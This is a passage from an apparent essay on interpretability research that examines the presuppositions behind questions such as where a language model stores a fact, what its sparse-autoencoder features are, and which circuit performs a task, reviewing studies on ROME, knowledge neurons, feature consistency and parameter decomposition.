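Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) treats an MLP layer's second weight matrix, W, as a memory. This matrix turns the activations of the layer's neurons into its output. The pattern of activations k is a key, and the output v = Wk is the value stored under it. ROME takes three steps to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris.

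1. It finds a key for the subject. It runs "Space Needle" through the model after each of 50 short random texts and averages the neurons' activations at the subject's last token. The result is k*.
2. It finds a value for the new fact. It searches for an output v* that would make the model predict "Paris" if the MLP layer produced it at that token, while changing as little as possible what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a".
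3. It changes W so that the key k* now gives the value v*.

The new matrix is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

and C summarizes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k* cancels the denominator and leaves Wk* + (v* − Wk*), which is v*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, which is small if k has little in common with k*. If a memory had only the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), and C were the identity matrix, a new value for (1, 0) would leave the value for (0, 1) exactly as it was.

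Meng and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, a dataset they built from false statements such as the one about Paris. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false object a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases for the edited prompt and 96.4% for paraphrases. For similar subjects, whose facts should stay the same, it gave the true object the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing.

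They then tried the edit at different layers and token positions. It worked best at the subject's last token, and it carried over to paraphrases best at layer 18, which was in the range they had found by tracing. They took this to confirm that facts are "indeed stored in the MLP modules" there.

The inference could fail because both results are averages over many facts. The two curves can peak in the same layers even if, for any particular fact, editing the layer with the largest tracing effect works no better than editing the others.

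### Comparing the two for each fact

Hase and colleagues checked whether tracing predicts editing for individual facts. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights in 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact facts that it completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they measured the share of the lost probability that tracing recovered, restoring the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers at a time. They then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers, one at a time, and gave each edit a rewrite score:

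(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the new, false object. An edit that raises it from 0.2 to 0.8 scores 0.75.

Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and related methods usually edit, but editing at layer 6 still changed those facts. At that layer, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly better on facts that tracing placed elsewhere. At most layers the correlation was close to zero.

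They also measured how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained (R²). The choice of edit layer had an R² of 0.947, the tracing effect 0.016, and both together 0.948. Knowing where tracing located a fact therefore added 0.1 percentage points to the variation explained by the choice of layer.

These numbers are less decisive than they look, because the R² of 0.947 seems to reflect mostly that ROME fails at the last layer. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation among those layers for tracing to predict. The prediction errors that Hase and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 0.32 for all the scores, close to the 0.31 that would result if eight layers scored 0.98 and the last scored zero.

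A fairer test uses outcomes that the choice of layer explains less fully. Layer accounts for only 0.279 of the variation (R²) in how well ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases, and adding the tracing effect raises this to 0.303. For an average of three measures of edit quality, R² rises from 0.620 to 0.629. Other editing methods give similar results on the rewrite score. R² rises from 0.677 to 0.678 for MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads its change over several layers, and from 0.756 to 0.758 for fine-tuning, which here means training a single layer further on the new statement. Even these small gains are not necessarily evidence for tracing, because the regression allows a separate slope for each layer, and a negative slope raises R² as much as a positive one. For ROME's average quality score, the relationship was somewhat negative at most layers.

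Hase and colleagues tested whether facts might be spread so widely that any layer holds part of them, in which case every edit would hit the right place. They looked at 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and found that tracing raised R² from 0.927 to 0.929. They got similar results with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, and a localization method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them. The ceiling on ROME's scores makes the headline figure less impressive, but the conclusion still holds.

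Inserting a false fact is also a rather different task from restoring a true one, which is what tracing does, so Hase and colleagues devised four more editing problems. The table shows each problem for the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", along with the largest gain in R² from tracing for any of four editing methods.

| Editing problem | Input | Aim | Largest gain from tracing |
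|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Normal | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.002 |
| Tracing Reversal | Normal | Make the corrupted run's output more likely | 0.015 |
| Fact Erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.003 |
| Fact Amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" more likely | 0.011 |
| Fact Forcing | Noise on the subject | Make "Spain" more likely | 0.032 |

Fact Forcing is a partial exception. When five layers were fine-tuned, the choice of layer left about 37% of the variation unexplained, and tracing accounted for a further 3.2%, roughly a tenth of the remainder. Fact Amplification has the same aim but uses a normal input, so the noise probably explains the difference. Tracing therefore has some predictive value for edits to the kind of noisy run used in tracing. But even for Fact Forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than following the tracing results.

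Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can work far from the layers where tracing places a fact because information builds up over many layers and a strong change at one can override it. Their hypothesis is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They see a difficulty with this, since later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones, and they cite a study in which rearranging layers badly damages a model. Meng and colleagues had cited what appears to be the same 2021 study as showing that the order makes little difference.

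### Two readings of the failure

Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing "answers a different question than model editing does". The tracing question is where a model's states carry factual information as it processes a prompt, and the editing question is where to intervene to change the model's output. They don't call tracing invalid, and they credit it with revealing the role of MLP layers at the subject's last token. Their distinction is close to the logic of questions, but they do not discuss presuppositions. The analysis that follows applies that logic to their results.

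If "stored" refers to what tracing measures, there is nothing wrong with "Where is this fact stored?", and "around layer 17" can be a true direct answer. That answer doesn't imply that layer 17 is the best one to edit, so the question doesn't presuppose this. The mistake was to believe that the answer would show which layer is best to edit. Similarly, someone can be right that a shop keeps its prices in a central database, even if reprogramming the till is just as good a way to change what customers pay. Hase and colleagues mostly write as if they read the question this way, since they ask why edits succeed at layers where the fact "is not actually stored".

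On the other reading, the question wrongly assumes that "stored" has a single meaning, when it has two that give different answers. Meng and colleagues tested where a fact is stored by editing it, which makes sense only if being stored in a place partly means being editable there. But if "stored" means "editable", a typical fact is not stored in just one place, because ROME can change it at eight of the nine layers tested. If "stored" means "carried by the model's states", the editing results don't show whether the fact is stored in one place or several.

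Both readings fit the data, and which one applies depends on what the asker meant. The question works for someone who only wants to know how information moves through the model, but someone who wants to know where to make a change would do better to ask that instead. The editing experiments do not show that the question has a false presupposition in every sense of "stored". In a third sense, perhaps the most natural one, a fact is stored in the weights that training used to record it. Evidence about this sense has to come from elsewhere, because tracing measures states rather than weights, and an edit can succeed by adding something new without changing the old record.

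### Knowledge neurons and rephrased questions

In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed a much more precise answer, that each fact is stored in a handful of MLP neurons, which they called *knowledge neurons*. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes and criticizes their method. The method scores each neuron by raising its activation from zero to its actual value and adding up how strongly the probability of the answer responds along the way. It keeps the neurons that score at least 20% of the maximum on a large enough share of prompts, then adjusts that share until two to five neurons remain. The small number is therefore partly a result of the procedure, which would tend to return a handful of neurons even if the fact depended on thousands.

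Dai and colleagues supported their claim by setting the activations of these neurons to zero, which made the correct answer less likely and left other words mostly unaffected. Niu and colleagues found that such changes shift probabilities but seldom change which word the model ranks first. Meng and colleagues had tested an editing method based on knowledge neurons. After editing, GPT-2 XL preferred the false object in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% before.

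Niu and colleagues then applied the method to a rule of grammar. "This" and "that" go with singular nouns, and "these" and "those" go with plural ones, as in "Carl cures those horses". The method traced this rule in BERT to just two neurons, one for singular and one for plural. So finding a few neurons this way is not evidence that they store factual knowledge in particular.

Niu and colleagues also argued that ROME does not edit knowledge. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". If an edit makes the model say that a dentist treats toothaches, it should also say that a dentist treats tooth pain. ROME's edits often failed such tests, and Meng and colleagues had already noted that reversing a statement takes a second edit. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.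 If that is right, the assumption of existence fails, because the fact is not in those layers. But these tests cover facts inserted by editing, and the model may well hold the facts it learned in training in a richer form.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested whether the same knowledge neurons turn up for a fact from training when the query is reworded. For each fact, they found the neurons for several rephrasings and divided the number that appeared for more than one rephrasing by the number of distinct neurons found. If three rephrasings gave the sets {a, b}, {b, c} and {d}, only b would appear more than once, and the score would be 1/4.

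In Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts had inconsistent neurons according to all three localization methods. The figure was 55% for Llama 2 7B and 42% for GPT-2. These percentages depend on the threshold for counting a fact as consistent, which was lenient. Even the facts that met it in Llama 3 had average consistency scores below 0.2.

Low overlap could be due to noisy methods, and the agreement among the three methods is weaker support than it seems because all of them are variants of the same scoring technique. An erasure experiment gives more direct evidence. Chen and colleagues set the weights of one query's neurons to zero and measured how far the erasure extended to other wordings, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Llama 3, the score was 0.30 for consistent facts and 0.04 for inconsistent ones. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings together raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40, but it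 also more than doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text. Erasure was unreliable even for the original wording, with a score of only about 0.3, so these neurons are at best part of what the model uses.

Chen and colleagues assume that neurons belong to a query rather than to a fact, and that attention selects among them. When they weakened the strongest attention scores, the activations of the relevant knowledge neurons fell, while those of other neurons changed little. On this view, "Which neurons store this fact?" often falsely presupposes that the same few neurons are used however the question is worded. Chen and colleagues explicitly reject this assumption, though they don't use logicians' terms. The question "Which neurons does the model use for this fact when the question has this wording?" avoids the assumption.

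### How a model recalls a fact

Another replacement question is what steps lead from the prompt to the answer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied these steps in GPT-2 and GPT-J in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). They wanted to find where critical information moves rather than where it is, and they contrast this aim with that of causal tracing.

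Only attention moves information between token positions, so "Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" (Geva et al., 2023) blocks the last position's attention to the subject's tokens for a few layers at a time and measures how much the probability of the answer falls. Blocking it in the middle-to-upper layers lowers the probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation, lowers it by 35% to 45%, at earlier layers. The last position therefore takes in the relation first and the subject afterwards.

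They next converted the state at the subject's last token into the words it would make most likely if it were the model's final state. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share is a rough measure of how much information the state contains about the subject. They then removed the outputs of attention and MLP layers in turn and found that the early MLP layers contributed most of this information.

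Recall then has three steps:

1. Early MLP layers add many of the subject's attributes to the state at its last token.
2. Attention brings the relation to the last position of the prompt.
3. Attention in upper layers uses the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject's state.

Attention heads, the separate units within each attention part that move information independently, typically perform the last step. Many of these heads have weights that themselves map subjects to attributes. Geva and colleagues observed this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions. The link from Beats Music to Apple may therefore depend on weights in both early MLP layers and later attention heads. If so, "Which layer stores it?" falsely assumes that a single layer does, and "Which MLP layer stores it?" also falsely assumes that the fact is stored only in MLP weights. This is an interpretation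 of their results. Geva and colleagues see their work as a contribution to localizing knowledge, though in different places from those Meng and colleagues emphasized.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that the final stage isn't a single extraction. They studied Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion weights, on prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and each component adds something to it, so researchers can calculate how much a component contributes directly to "Italy" or "Spain". Four kinds of contribution add up:

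- *Subject heads* attend to "Colosseum" and promote its attributes, whether or not the prompt asks for them. One such head promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks for his country.
- *Relation heads* attend to "country" and promote many countries, with little regard to the subject.
- *Mixed heads* attend to both and do both jobs.
- *MLP layers* promote many answers that suit the relation.

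Suppose, with invented numbers, that subject heads add 2 to "Italy" and 2 to "Rome", while relation heads add 2 to "Italy" and 2 to "Spain". Each group alone leaves the right answer, "Italy", tied with a wrong one, but together they give "Italy" 4 and the others 2 each. Most individual components in Pythia could not do the task alone.

This result means that the question "Which component produces the answer?" falsely assumes that only one does. It is weaker evidence about where the fact is stored. Relation heads hold no information about the Colosseum, so one could still argue that the fact is stored in whatever supplies the Colosseum's attributes, and that the other components only help to express it. The dataset was also small and written by hand, and Chughtai and colleagues counted the model as correct if the right answer was among its top ten predictions, although it usually ranked first.

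### When a successful edit is evidence of location

A successful edit is evidence that a fact is stored in a certain place only if the edit would be less likely to succeed were the fact stored elsewhere. In GPT-J, ROME edits at layer 6 worked about equally well whether or not tracing located the fact there. Their success is therefore almost no evidence about which facts are stored at layer 6.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) makes this argument with an experiment on truthfulness, a general behaviour rather than a stored fact. It follows an earlier study that trained probes, small models that predict a property from activations, on each of the 1,024 attention heads of Alpaca-7B and selected the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed direction to those heads made the model more truthful. In Wang and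 Veitch's replication, this worked much better than adding one to 16 random heads, which seems to be the right comparison for testing localization.

But the fixed directions came from the same activation statistics that had picked out the heads, which may have given those heads an unfair advantage. So Wang and Veitch used training to search for the best edit at each set of heads. The best edit at the selected heads was about as effective as fine-tuning across all the heads, but the best edit at random heads was often just as effective. They then tried 24 heads one at a time and found five that each worked as well as the full set, though none of the five had scored well with the probes.

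They conclude that successful edits provide "little to no evidence" of location. Their result shows clearly that a behaviour can be controlled from more than one place. It is less clear that tests should always use the best possible edit. A powerful edit can build a new mechanism wherever one is possible, whereas a weak edit may need to work through an existing one. If so, a weak edit that works in only one place could still be evidence of location, provided that the choice of edit doesn't favour that place from the start. Showing this requires trying the edit elsewhere and finding that it fails, so a demonstration at a single layer is not enough.

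The location of a fact inserted by ROME is not in doubt, because ROME adds a rank-one matrix (a single column multiplied by a single row) to one layer's weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains how to use this form to identify the edited layer, and how to identify the edited relation from the altered weights. "Where did the edit insert this fact?" therefore has a true answer, and the weights contain evidence of it. But this doesn't extend to the facts a model learned in training, when each example can change weights throughout the network.

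### Training knowledge into a chosen place

Researchers can decide before training where a network will store certain knowledge, instead of searching for it afterward. For each training example, a gradient specifies how to change each weight to reduce the model's error. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) proposes multiplying these gradients by masks that depend on the example. A mask usually consists of ones and zeros, and the zeros block changes, so that chosen data affects only a chosen region of the network.

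Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant for removing dangerous capabilities. They set aside some attention heads and MLP neurons in every block for the knowledge they want to remove. Text labelled as belonging to that topic can change only the weights set aside for it. For text labelled as safe, the model runs with those weights at zero, so it learns to do without them. Text with no clear label can change all the weights. After training, the researchers set the dedicated weights to zero permanently.

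They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, aiming to remove its knowledge of biology. At any given level of performance on other topics, it was worse at biology than models trained on data with the biology articles filtered out. The method took about 6% more computation. In a smaller test, with stories in English and Spanish, they left some of the Spanish text unlabelled. That text still changed mainly the weights set aside for Spanish, which explains why the method tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does. In that test, however, the model was worse at English than one trained on filtered data.

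A model that becomes bad at biology when some of its weights are deleted may still hold some biology knowledge in the rest of the network, in a form it cannot use without the deleted weights. To test this, Shilov and colleagues retrained the model on biology and counted how much text it needed to match a model that had never had anything removed. It needed 92 million tokens, the same as a model trained on strictly filtered data with few articles on biology or neighbouring subjects. A model whose biology had been suppressed after ordinary training needed only 13 million. Little usable biology seems to have remained outside the deleted weights.

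For such a model, "Where is the knowledge of biology?" has a nearly true direct answer because training made the question's presuppositions nearly true. The answer is a set of weights spread over every block, so asking which single layer holds the knowledge would still presuppose something false. The answer also covers a whole subject that the researchers chose before training. Saying where the model stores one particular fact about biology, or anything about the Space Needle, is as hard as before.

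## What are the model's features?

Every direct answer to the question "What are the model's features?" is a complete list, so the question presupposes that exactly one list is correct. "How many features are there?" likewise presupposes that there is one correct number. The dictionary of directions that a sparse autoencoder learns from a model's activations looks like an answer to the first question.

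Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this assumption in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* and, unusually, called it a presupposition themselves. They discuss the hope that autoencoders could list all of a model's features, which might let people check that the model will never lie. They write that such hopes "seem to presuppose that there is a unique, objective decomposition". They are discussing hopes, not the logic of questions, but the assumption is the same.

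In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say the correct list of features would be unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature divides into smaller ones). They call such a list *canonical*. One could exist even if autoencoders are bad at finding it, so a fault in an autoencoder's list is not necessarily evidence against the presupposition that a canonical list exists.

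### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the activations x from one place in the model and computes an activation for each latent in its dictionary. The decoder has a direction for each latent. It multiplies each direction by the latent's activation and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

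Here f is the list of latent activations, the Ws are matrices of weights, the bs are constants, and σ is a simple function such as setting negative values to zero. Training looks for the weights that minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty for using many latents at once, often the sum of their activations, and λ is the penalty's weight. In a design called TopK, the encoder instead keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero.

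In the earlier triangle of three features in two neurons, the read-out can serve as an autoencoder's encoder because it recovers the strength of any feature that is on alone. A decoder with the same three directions then reproduces the neurons' activations exactly. If the autoencoder had latents only for features 1 and 2, it would return (0, 0) whenever feature 3 was on alone.

Three is the right number of latents here because the example stipulates three features. Nobody knows the right number for a language model, and the researcher has to choose the dictionary size before training. The length of the resulting list therefore mostly reflects that choice rather than a measurement of the model.

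### Larger dictionaries

If a canonical list of features existed and autoencoders could find it, larger autoencoders should add missing features until the list was complete, and further increases in size should not change it. Leask and colleagues compared eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They measured how alike two latents were by cosine similarity, the dot product of their directions scaled to length 1. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

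They then tried "stitching", which means moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Latents with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary (a similarity below 0.7) tended to reduce its reconstruction error, so they supplied information it lacked. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Latents with a close counterpart tended to make the reconstruction worse, because they added the same information a second time.

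So small dictionaries are incomplete, but a canonical list might still exist and be very long. Larger dictionaries pose a harder problem for such a list because they also redescribe what the smaller ones already covered. In *feature splitting*, several narrow latents replace a broad one. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64, a code that writes computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary it became three latents, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. It is hard to see what would make either description the correct one.

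Larger dictionaries also combine features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes with six perpendicular directions of length 1. A dictionary with six latents reconstructs a blue square from "blue" and "square", each with activation 1, so the penalty is 2λ if S is the sum of activations. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each coloured shape. Its "blue square" direction, also scaled to length 1, needs an activation of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the lower penalty pushes training towards the nine combinations rather than the six features that make them up, as long as the dictionary has room. Leask and colleagues describe this effect of the penalty and give the example of colours and shapes.

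To find out whether real latents are combinations, researchers trained another autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them for each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into pieces that included science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's pieces, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

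The pieces accounted for only 55% of the variance in the large dictionary's directions, so its latents may be more than combinations of those pieces. Someone also chose the meta-SAE's dictionary size, and nothing shows that its own latents are atomic. They do resemble the latents of ordinary autoencoders of similar size, which makes it less likely that they are artifacts of the method. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of atomic features, and they are uncertain whether canonical units exist at all.

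### Feature absorption

Some faults in a dictionary clearly come from the autoencoder. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 2B and found a latent that seemed to respond to words starting with S, but it did not respond to "short". Instead, a different latent for forms of the word "short" was active, and its direction contained some of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating this second latent had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, but ablating what remained after removing the "starts with S" part had no significant effect.

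Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption*, and it has the same cause as the blue square. Whenever "short" occurs, "starts with S" is also true. Training penalizes two active latents more than one that covers both, so it merges the general feature into the specific latent, and the general latent stops activating on that word. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, hundreds in all.

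The researchers also produced absorption in a small simulation with four perpendicular features and an autoencoder with exactly four latents. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they were independent, but absorption appeared when one feature could occur only together with another. "What are the features?" has a true answer in this simulation, because the researchers put the features there, and the autoencoder's latents didn't match them even though it had the right number. Absorption is therefore a reason to distrust autoencoders, but it doesn't show that the question has a false presupposition.

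### Different seeds

A number called the seed determines an autoencoder's random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same data in the same order but different seeds. They then paired every latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other, using an algorithm that maximized the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

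The two dictionaries shared only 42% of their latents. For dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its nearest partner in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words.

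Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose note that previous work on GPT-2 found more than 90% of latents in common, but used smaller dictionaries and a different design. In their own tests, overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training.

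Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that researchers can achieve consistency across runs and should make it a goal. They also pair latents one to one, and their score is the average similarity of the pairs. For TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on Pythia 160M, the score was 0.80. This score is not comparable with the 42%, which is the share of latents above a threshold. The 0.80 also comes from a smaller dictionary at a different place in the model, with settings chosen to give the highest consistency. The two studies also disagree about which designs are stable. Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable than autoencoders with a penalty on the sum of activations, while Song and colleagues found it among the most stable.

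Agreement was higher for latents that were active more often, with an average similarity of 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most common. This matters if the features people care about most, such as ones related to deception, are rare.

Runs can disagree even when a correct list of features exists. Song and colleagues trained dictionaries with 160 latents in a simulation with 80 true features. The dictionaries had a match score of 0.95 with the true features but only 0.77 with each other, because the spare latents gave each run several acceptable ways to represent the same feature.

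They also adapt a theorem about when a dictionary is unique. Suppose every input is a combination of at most k directions, and no two different combinations of that size give the same activations. Suppose also that two dictionaries of the same size meet this condition and reconstruct everything perfectly, using at most k latents per input. Then, given enough suitable data, the two dictionaries are identical except for the order and scaling of their latents.

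Real autoencoders do not reconstruct activations perfectly. The theorem guarantees uniqueness with k(m choose k)² suitable inputs for m latents, which is about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ inputs for 16,384 latents even when k is only 2. Less data may be enough in practice. A more fundamental limitation is that the theorem compares dictionaries of the same size, so it cannot be used to determine which size is correct. It could justify asking "What are the features in a dictionary of this size?" but not "How many features are there?"

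Dictionaries trained with different seeds can also agree and still be wrong about the model's features, because the sparsity penalty favours absorption whatever the seed. Every run might produce the same "starts with S" latent that doesn't activate on "short". Consistency is good evidence that a latent is not an accident of one training run, but weaker evidence that the model uses the feature people think it represents.

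### What survives, and what is useful

One can instead ask what different dictionaries have in common. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart in an independently trained autoencoder. The stable latents, those likely to reappear, carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable ones contributed little and mostly responded to rare surface details.

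However, although the unstable latents did not reappear individually, together they tended to fall within subspaces that did, so they were not simply noise. Two runs can yield the same plane with different axes, just as rotating the triangle changed which neurons represented its features without affecting the read-out. For that part of the model, a question about the plane can have a reproducible answer even when a question about the directions within it does not. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from several runs to build more stable dictionaries that explained as much of the variance.

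Another replacement is "Which dictionary serves this task?" Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing by results, though they offer no rule for predicting the best one. Chanin and colleagues found an autoencoder with separate latents for words starting with upper-case and lower-case L, and point out that either one latent or two might be more useful, depending on the purpose. Even a useful dictionary may not be the best tool, since a probe trained to detect first letters outperformed every autoencoder they compared.

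Song and colleagues accept that a non-unique dictionary can be useful but argue that it must be stable to be useful to science, because otherwise nobody can reuse or check the interpretations of its latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a reason to test for stability separately, since good functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. Stability matters less to someone looking for one unexpected association in a model, who can take a latent from a single run and test it directly. But certifying that no feature for lying exists requires a complete list, and a dictionary cannot provide one if most of its latents are missing from the next run.

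### Features that are not single directions

Sparse autoencoders also assume that each feature is one direction, with a strength that can vary. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates divides it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. A feature described by several numbers may still be reducible. The latitude and longitude of a place could be two independent features, and breeds of dog could be many features of which only one is ever on.

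A circle passes this test because its two coordinates constrain each other. If day d of the week has the coordinates (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)), the second must be 0 whenever the first is 1. Engels and colleagues found the days of the week in such a circle, in calendar order, in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping autoencoder latents with similar directions. An autoencoder can cover a circle only with many latents that point to different parts of it, and Paulo and Belrose suggest that autoencoders trained with different random seeds might divide up such a feature in different ways.

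A circle could be a pattern the model never uses, so Engels and colleagues tested prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. They then moved the starting day to another position on the circle and set the rest of its representation to an average value. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activations for that word. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 right, barely better than guessing. Other examples were hard to find. Out of 1,000 groups of latents in GPT-2, the circles for days, months and years ranked between 9th and 28th on a measure of irreducibility, and they could not say whether the other high-ranking groups were meaningful.

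Researchers have since reported many curved arrangements, such as a helix for numbers. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, ask whether the points between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" shifts Monday's position toward Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gupta and colleagues found that clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving Wednesday's activation along the ring hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train's departure, but moving it in a direction off the ring changed the prediction by one to two hours.

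Moving an early activation around the ring in equal steps changed later layers little near each day and rapidly between days. Activations for weekdays in ordinary web text did not fill the gaps between days. The model seems to have seven separate states that happen to form a circle.

This makes the features harder to count. One could describe the arrangement as a single two-dimensional feature, because the plane contains the order of the days and the models use it for calendar arithmetic. One could also describe it as seven directions, with one active at a time. Neighbouring directions, if evenly spaced, would have a cosine similarity of about 0.62, so reading out one day with a weighted sum would partly pick up the next. Engels and colleagues did not require continuity, so the newer result does not refute their definition. But it leaves the question "Is this one feature or seven?" without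 an obvious answer until someone settles what "feature" means.

### What parts do the weights divide into?

A list of features describes a model's activations but not the machinery that produces them. Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, each of which reads one direction and writes another. As *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) summarizes the approach, there are four requirements:

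1. The parts add up to the original weights.
2. Parts that an input does not need can be removed in any combination without changing the output.
3. Each part is as simple as possible.
4. Each input needs as few parts as possible.

During training, a second network estimates which parts each input needs, and an adversarial search looks for the removals of unneeded parts that damage the output most. Requiring the output to stay right under these removals discourages the method from splitting one part into several. Suppose one part doubles an activation, and the method tries to replace it with two copies that each handle half the inputs. For any input, one copy counts as unneeded, so the output has to be right whether that copy is on or off. But with both on, the activation is four times its original value instead of twice.

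Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. The method had 38,912 parts available but used about 10,000 of them, with an average of 205 at each token position. When they varied the number available from half to four times the original, the number in regular use, counted somewhat differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate an MLP layer, used nearly all their latents at every size. The method therefore gives a much steadier answer to "How many parts are there?" than a dictionary gives to "How many features are there?"

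The parts themselves were less consistent across seeds. The best-matching directions that parts read or write had an average similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.13 before training. For whole parts, the average was 0.28. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.61 to 0.81 on a similar measure. Bushnaq and colleagues think it quite possible that no single set of true mechanisms exists and that many different decompositions are equally faithful to the network. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) also notes that a weight matrix can generally be decomposed in many ways, and uses the model's activations to narrow the choice.

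The method does not yet meet its own requirements either. When the model runs with only the parts the method classes as necessary, it predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. A longer adversarial search also finds combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts whose removal drastically changes the output. The new question also presupposes, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge, that a network does not use all of its mechanisms equally on every input. If it did, it would have no separable parts to find.

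*Targeted Recovery* presents a method that looks only for the parts of the weights that process a chosen set of data, which takes much less computation than decomposing the whole model. The narrower question of which parts the model uses on those inputs can have a useful answer even if nobody ever produces a complete list. Different runs could still divide the parts used on those inputs differently.

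## Which circuit performs the task?

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, along with the connections between them, that supposedly performs a given task. Every direct answer to "Which circuit performs the task?" names one subset and rules out the others, so the question presupposes that exactly one subset performs the task. Researchers usually also want to know how the circuit works, and they tend to assume it carries out exactly one algorithm.

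Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, list published phrases such as "discover the circuit" and point out that researchers seem to assume, without stating it, that the circuit is unique. They use terms from statistics rather than the logic of questions, but the assumption they test is a presupposition.

### How researchers find and test a circuit

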